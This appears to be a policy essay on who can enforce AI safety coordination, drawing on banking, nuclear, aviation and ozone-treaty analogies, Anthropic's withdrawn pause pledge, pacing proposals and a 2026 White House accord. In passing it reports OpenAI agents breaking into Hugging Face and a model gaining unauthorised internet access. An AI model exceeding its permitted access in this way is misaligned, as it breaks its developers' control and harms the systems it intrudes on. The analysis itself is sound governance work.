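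Some of the industry's behaviour fits this account. Anthropic funds a campaign for more oversight, which it can afford better than a small competitor could. OpenAI helped shape transparency laws in California and New York, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, describes a strategy of persuading large states to adopt similar rules until they amount to a national standard. Infobae reports that OpenAI has also discussed antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. The companies could use that protection to warn each other about dangerous model behaviour, or perhaps to coordinate against newcomers.

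None of this shows that the motive is commercial. Anthropic would make the same donation if it feared an accident, and one set of national rules is easier for everybody to follow. Many proposals also exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act's audit duties, for instance, would apply only to companies that spend heavily on AI. Such a rule burdens incumbents rather than start-ups, although it might still discourage a mid-sized company from growing.

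Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' own safety work, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, can direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control. In 2024, for example, Anthropic argued that California shouldn't legislate "too prescriptively, too early" because the science of testing was too new. Yew and Judge analyse how such work could affect regulation, but they don't measure whether it has changed any law or claim that it fails to make AI safer. If regulators adopt the companies' methods, the people best qualified to enforce the rules will be people the companies trained, so the choice of standard will partly determine who enforces it.

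### What selects for strictness

Disasters can reverse these filters. In the early 1960s thalidomide, a drug doctors had prescribed to pregnant women, caused birth defects and deaths among thousands of babies. Birhane and colleagues cite the tragedy as a turning point in drug regulation. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug despite pressure from the manufacturer's American partner, and in 1961 she looked like an obstacle to an ordinary product. In 1962 President Kennedy gave her an award and Congress strengthened her agency's powers.

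Disasters select for stricter regulators only after people have been harmed, and only if they can trace the harm to its source. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was much milder than the thalidomide disaster, but it and other incidents have already drawn scrutiny, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The most severe AI catastrophes might leave little opportunity to appoint better regulators.

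Legal penalties can drive out lenient enforcers before a disaster of that size. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for the energy company Enron, and its clients moved to competitors within months. The Supreme Court later overturned its conviction. Whether penalties make leniency unprofitable for an AI auditor depends largely on how much the auditor has to lose. An auditor might earn $2 million a year from a developer whose serious fault it overlooks, with a 1% chance each year that the fault leads to a $500 million judgment against the auditor. The expected cost is $5 million a year, more than the auditor earns from the developer. But an auditor with only $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $0.5 million and it still profits from leniency.

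Voters pushed for stricter AI rules in 2026. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of them said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote far-reaching state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in Congress. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas each beat a Republican incumbent after campaigning on unease about data centres. Republicans in Texas lost nearly every statewide race, although Elon Musk had spent roughly $224 million supporting them. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money.

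Democrats did well in much of the country, though, so nobody can say how many of those votes were about AI. Many voters were also angry about data centres near their homes, and a politician who wins by opposing one may have little interest in how a developer tests its models. Elections probably select most reliably for politicians who are strict about harms that voters can already see.

Buyers who want a credible certificate can also keep strict auditors in business. A hospital that relies on an AI system bears the consequences of its mistakes, so it may prefer a supplier that has passed a difficult test. In the auditing market described earlier, such buyers might lead a tenth of the lenient auditors' clients to switch to strict ones each year, while a fifth of the strict auditors' clients still leave. The strict share would then settle at one third instead of shrinking towards zero, and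 the average failure rate would settle at 20%. Some of the developers that switched would already have been safe and wanted to prove it, so the certificate would screen them as a treaty screens states.

For this to work, buyers have to know which auditors are strict. Published failure rates would help a little, but an auditor might have a low rate because it is lenient or because its clients are careful. Repeat tests by an independent team would be more informative. Buyers also pay mainly for protection from faults that affect them. A hospital would reject an assistant that invents drug doses, but it has little commercial reason to ask whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon.

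## What makes binding coordination feasible when enforcers have a stake

Few bodies can stop an AI developer without losing something themselves. Binding coordination, in which several developers or states accept limits they cannot drop without penalty, therefore has to work with reluctant enforcers. It can tolerate more reluctance if it needs only one enforcer to act than if it needs all of them.

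### When all must act and when one is enough

Suppose five enforcers decide independently whether to act against a developer. If all five must act to stop the developer, and each acts with a probability of 0.8, they succeed 0.8^5 = 33% of the time. If any one of them can stop the developer alone, but each acts with a probability of only 0.2, all five fail to act 0.8^5 = 33% of the time, so at least one stops the developer the other 67% of the time. Enforcement is about twice as likely to succeed in the second case, even though each enforcer is less likely to act, because only one of them has to.

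Which case applies depends mostly on whether the developer can go elsewhere. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so all three would have to refuse before Anthropic ran out. Compulsory insurance fails if one careless insurer will sell the policy, and an audit rule fails if one lenient auditor will sign. A pledge among developers to slow down also needs every developer to take part, because a company that carries on can take the others' customers.

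A single enforcer can hold up a developer that needs something from every enforcer. A new data centre, for example, needs chips, a grid connection and building permits, and none of these can replace the others. Texas's grid operator held up large projects without help from the federal government. Similarly, one evaluator or employee can warn the public even if everyone else keeps quiet.

Some schemes work only if several parties act in turn. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill described earlier, a verification organisation would report an imminent danger and the commerce secretary would then decide whether to suspend the work. If each did its part with a probability of 0.8, the scheme would work 64% of the time. If the secretary's wish for growth cut the secretary's probability to 0.2, it would work only 16% of the time.

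The 67% assumes that the five enforcers decide independently, but enforcers that all profit from AI growth will tend to hesitate over the same cases. At the extreme they all act or all fail to act, and five are no better than one. For the cases in between, suppose that the common stake makes all five decide alike with probability c, and that otherwise they decide separately:

chance that at least one acts = 0.2c + 0.67(1 − c)

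chance that all five act = 0.8c + 0.33(1 − c)

| c | One is enough, each acts with probability 0.2 | All must act, each acts with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 71% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

A common interest lowers the first figure towards 20% but raises the second towards 80%. Copying each other is therefore useful among developers when a pledge needs all of them, but it is a problem among cloud providers when the system relies on one of them to act differently from the rest.

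Adding one enforcer with a different interest helps more than adding several with the same one. If five enforcers always decide alike, a sixth of the same kind leaves the chance that at least one acts at 20%, but an outsider who decides independently and acts a fifth of the time raises it to 36%. A state attorney general or the European Commission might be such an outsider. Proposals for Congress to stop states from making their own AI laws would remove some of these outsiders, although states that compete for data centres aren't fully independent of the industry either.

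Giving many bodies the power to stop a developer also produces more mistakes. If each of five enforcers had a 5% chance of halting a safe developer in a given year, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. Some halts might be deliberate abuses. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had used its power over suppliers to punish a critic, and a rival cloud company could misuse a similar power. Quick appeals would limit the damage, and so would making halts expire unless a court renews them.

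### Penalties for banks that look away

Banks have much the same conflict of interest as cloud providers, because they earn money from customers whose payments they have to question. American law requires them to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Prosecutors can charge a bank that neglects these duties even if it did not intend to help a criminal. Penalties for weak controls and for breaking sanctions have been large.

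| Firm | Year | Approximate American penalties |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 2012 | $1.9bn |
| BNP Paribas (sanctions) | 2014 | $8.9bn |
| Danske Bank | 2022 | $2bn |
| Binance (a cryptocurrency exchange) | 2023 | $4.3bn |
| TD Bank | 2024 | $3.1bn |

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, left about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, according to the US Justice Department. Its managers held down spending on controls while the business grew, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The penalties were well over a third of the parent company's 2023 profit. A regulator also capped the assets of TD's American retail banks at about $434 billion, which may have hurt more than the fine because the bank had planned to expand in the United States.

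A growth cap would be a suitable penalty for companies that fail to enforce AI rules, because their interest in growth makes them reluctant to enforce. A cloud provider that ignored an order to halt a customer could be barred from adding data-centre capacity for frontier developers until it fixed its controls. The cap would cost the provider more as AI became more profitable, whereas a fixed fine would shrink relative to its profits.

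Fines alone would deter violations only if detection were nearly certain. By the earlier estimate, halting Anthropic for three months would cost Amazon about $9 billion, so a penalty as large as BNP's would just about match that cost only if Amazon were sure of paying it. But detection should be easier than in banking, because a regulator can check whether a named customer's machines are still running, while a bank has to pick out a few criminal payments from billions of ordinary ones.

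The evidence on whether the banking rules reduce crime is discouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, later estimated that European authorities confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. In a 2020 review, the policy researcher Ronald Pol concluded that compliance cost more than a hundred times the amount of criminal money recovered. These figures depend on rough guesses about the total, and they leave out crimes deterred by the difficulty of moving the money. Even so, the results are disappointing for such an expensive system.

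High penalties may even make the reports less useful. In the economist Előd Takáts's "crying wolf" model, a bank that fears a fine reports harmless payments to protect itself, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. American financial firms now file more than four million reports a year. Banks have also closed the accounts of charities and small money-transfer firms, which bring in little profit and look risky. By analogy, a cloud provider that fears penalties might drop a small university laboratory and keep OpenAI. A duty to obey specific orders about a few named customers would avoid much of this over-reporting and exclusion, and sanctions law already works that way.

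The penalties also depend on a government that is willing to impose them. In October 2025 President Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls. Earlier that year an Abu Dhabi investor had paid for a $2 billion stake in Binance with a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company. The White House denied any impropriety and said that the previous administration had persecuted Zhao. Whatever the reason for the pardon, it gave other executives less reason to fear penalties.

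### Taking promotion away from the regulator

American governments have repeatedly dealt with a dual mandate by splitting the agency or rewriting its duties. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s some of its own scientists doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused its managers of playing down those doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

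Five years later, after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still had some influence on the NRC, which had inherited many of its predecessor's staff and habits. But the NRC became strict enough that the nuclear industry complained for decades about slow and costly licensing. In 2024, half a century after regulation was separated from promotion, Congress began to reverse the separation by telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

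The Minerals Management Service leased offshore oilfields, collected royalties on the oil and inspected the rigs. The agency brought the government more than $10 billion in a typical year, so a delay for safety also delayed revenue. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within weeks, the interior secretary announced that he would split the agency into three to separate leasing, safety and revenue.

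A national commission on the spill blamed the pressure for revenue, but also found that the inspectors had too little money and training. The government split the agency, but six years after the spill, Congress's auditors reported that the new safety bureau's reorganisation had not resolved old weaknesses in its oversight. The bureau still answered to the same interior secretary as the people who sold the leases.

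The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a clear example of a regulator that stayed dependent on its industry after losing its legal duty to promote it. Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. The FAA still let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 87% of the certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Faulty flight-control software on that aircraft later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

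The FAA delegated certification work partly because it lacked the staff. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all certification itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020 Congress tightened control over the Boeing employees who act for the agency. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production of the model at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. The agency was prepared to restrict the growth of its largest manufacturer when the public was angry enough.

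These reforms don't isolate the effect of separation, because each followed a scandal or a disaster and came with other changes. But they suggest that separation removes one reason for leniency without reducing the regulator's need for money and expertise. An AI regulator outside the Commerce Department would no longer have to worry about exports, but it could still end up like the FAA if it relied on developers to run its tests.

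The United States did the opposite in October 2026, when President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, among its leaders. Ferguson now helps to promote companies whose safety incidents his agency is investigating.

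### When restraint pays

If restraint were profitable, enforcers would have no reluctance to overcome. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded. Substitutes would have cost more, and few customers would have paid extra while CFCs were legal.

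In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, and in 1988 it promised to stop making them. It stood to gain commercially, because a ban would create a market for substitutes that only a few chemical companies could develop. It was also responding to the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, and it feared lawsuits and a stricter law at home. But the change cost DuPont little, since CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of its sales.

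The treaty's trade measures gave countries a similar reason to join. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later also stopped selling CFCs to them and buying their products that contained CFCs. Countries that stayed out therefore lost customers and supplies, and their losses grew as more countries joined, whereas outsiders in Barrett's model get a treaty's benefits without contributing. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every country eventually joined. Downs and colleagues had reason to call the treaty's first commitments shallow, but members later replaced the original 50% cut with a complete phase-out as substitutes became available.

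Enforcement has also worked when somebody cheated. In 2018 scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply.

AI differs from CFCs in several ways. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but a developer that holds back a more capable model has no equally attractive product to sell instead. CFCs were 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas frontier models are most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, and sales to data centres are most of Nvidia's. Unlike CFC emissions, secret training leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and armies want AI, whereas none wanted CFCs. The American government estimated that the country would gain far more than it spent by cutting CFCs, even if no other country did. For AI to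 be comparable, an American president would have to believe much the same about a pause that China did not join.

The trade measures carry over to AI better than the substitutes do. States that make chips and the machines that produce them could agree to sell only to countries that enforce a limit on AI, and countries outside the agreement would then fall behind instead of benefiting. Parts of the chip business might also gain from regulation, as DuPont did. Nvidia's cryptographic proof of a chip's identity works only on its two newest generations, so a law requiring such proof in every large data centre would make older chips obsolete and increase sales of new ones. A limit on the total amount of computing would instead reduce Nvidia's sales.

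Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks companies already benefit from safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become interested in it. This is his own account, and he gives no figures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

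A reward for growth can easily be mistaken for a reward for responsibility. Before its share offer, Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that would receive 5% of its shares. The National reports that the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set level. Charities and communities that expected money from the fund would therefore benefit from faster growth. If the extra shares depended on passing outside safety tests instead, they would have a reason to ask about the results.

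### The pledge Anthropic withdrew and the staff who asked for coordination

In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace.

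Nobody outside Anthropic could punish it for this, because it had written the policy and kept the right to change it. Its most influential shareholders, Amazon and Google, stood to gain if it kept developing AI. Customers could have left, but few had bought Claude because of a promise to stop development. In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic was claiming that p, the danger it could avert by stopping alone, was close to zero. That may well be true, but every other developer can say the same, so the argument does more to explain why unilateral pledges don't last than to excuse any one company.

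Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev. The post objects that Anthropic would never have to keep this promise because one rival would always refuse. If five developers each agreed 80% of the time and decided independently, the condition would hold about a third of the time. The objection is too pessimistic if companies follow each other's lead, but it is right that one rival's firm refusal is enough to prevent the condition from being met.

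In July, employees of AI companies wrote a letter calling for coordination. If a developer breaks its word, staff can punish it by leaving, and experienced researchers are hard to replace. Staff pressure has had some effect, as when OpenAI employees' objections led Greg Brockman to drop a planned political donation. But many employees own shares. An employee with $5 million of Anthropic stock would lose $250,000 if a pause cut the price by 5%, and would lose future share grants by resigning. A researcher who leaves in protest may also end up at a rival that moves just as fast. Staff are probably better placed to expose a broken promise than to make the company keep it.

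### Amodei's proposal in September

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow improvements in model capabilities. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed starting with the embedded evaluators described earlier, then agreeing on limits among developers in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with governments such as China's. Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the evaluators.

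Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a version of the idea. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that several days later none of the companies had named a model it would delay. Vice President Vance said the companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

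American law could punish AI companies for keeping an agreement to slow down, but it would not punish a company for breaking one. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that regulators or courts could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Courts also don't enforce unlawful contracts, so a company that kept the agreement could not sue one that broke it. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver for this reason. A waiver would let the companies talk, but it would not create a penalty for leaving the agreement.

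The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the public should not want such a waiver, because the resulting rules would protect Anthropic from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but observes that the company asking everybody to slow down is the one in front. However, a limit on the most capable models could also help smaller developers catch up, while the leaders earned money for longer from their existing models.

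Without a legal penalty, rivals can punish a defector only by speeding up too, which ends the agreement. That threat works if they discover the breach before the defector has gained much. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A breach that stayed secret for three months could therefore decide who leads.

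Evaluators would help most by making the discovery of breaches quicker and more certain. If they raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 80%, the penalty needed to deter a breach would be an eighth as large.

According to thezvi's commentary, the evaluators have so far received less than the full employee-like access that Amodei promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, the yearly payment would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract more easily than a small non-profit could. But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so it would have reason to worry that a bad report could hurt that business.

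The two governments whose help Amodei needed both reacted badly. Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The charge had some basis, since Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China. Those controls would strengthen the American lead that he thinks makes a slowdown feasible, but they make China less likely to join one.

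### The delays announced in November

On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training in September after one of its models gained unauthorised internet access.

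These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic view of developers' incentives, because both companies accepted a competitive disadvantage without being ordered to by an outside body. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay was partial, because smaller research projects continued.

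Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. Techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The prospectus for Anthropic's share offer provides a partial check. It had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could lead to lawsuits from investors and action by financial regulators. Shareholders who lost money would gain by suing, so a stock-market listing creates enforcers with a motive to act. But they would be enforcing honesty towards investors, and would have no case against a company that told them it had decided to speed up.

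According to the same post, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise can't be attributed to the essay. Still, it suggests investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss. If short pauses cost shareholders this little, Amazon would have much less to fear from a brief halt than the 5% fall assumed earlier implies. A mandatory halt for breaking a rule would probably worry investors more than a voluntary delay.

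Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer and let a government agency extend it. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a ban on training or releasing models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards.

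With such a law, a federal agency could punish a defector, provided the penalty was large enough. With a fine of $1 million a day, as under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that ignored a 90-day wait would pay $90 million, about what Anthropic owes Amazon in minimum payments every three days. An order to stop using the model would be much harder to ignore than the fine.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They would limit how far AI could surpass human intelligence and raise the limit in stages as companies proved they could control each level. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. A company accused of exceeding the limit could therefore dispute the measurement, which is a serious weakness in a rule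 for the whole industry. UA.News notes that the proposal does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Congress's incentives for and against creating a real penalty are now more evenly balanced. Members who voted for one would risk slower growth and losing the industry's campaign money. But in an AP-NORC poll reported by The National, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and control in Washington will shift after the November elections. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further, which would keep fifty other possible enforcers. Critics have some reason to check the details, because a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones.

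### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the only text that both the government and the leading developers have signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the accord, each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

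Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Two of the three largest cloud providers therefore made no commitment, and the accord would not have required them to act against a customer even if they had signed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the signatories also did not choose a common auditor or testing method. Each can pick its own auditor, which creates the problems that random assignment of auditors solved in Gujarat.

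Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal penalty. The administration could still punish a company that ignored it by withholding contracts or export licences. But the accord is Trump's own achievement, so he would gain little by announcing that a signatory had broken it, unless he already wanted a quarrel with that company. The treatment of Anthropic shows that officials can be harsh with a developer they dislike. Such selective punishment would give companies a reason to stay on good terms with the president rather than a reason to keep the accord.

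Existing laws offer two other routes. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when firms broke their own privacy promises. A developer that advertised an independent audit but never arranged one might be vulnerable. Ferguson's place in the Super Intelligence Force makes him unlikely to target the industry's leaders first. State attorneys general have similar powers, and some would gain votes by using them.

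Shareholders could also sue the directors. After the 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders proceed with a claim that the board had failed to oversee safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it in 2021. A committee that receives written warnings under the accord would find it harder to deny knowing of a danger. But shareholders sue after they have lost money, and a settlement of that size would be small for a company worth a trillion dollars.

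The accord's wording leaves room to turn its steps into law later, and the government has begun to set dates. On 3 December officials met the six signatories, who agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Super Intelligence Force's report on AI's risks and opportunities should follow around the start of February, 120 days after the force was created. Anthropic could start its delayed training run in January, before its board committee has met.
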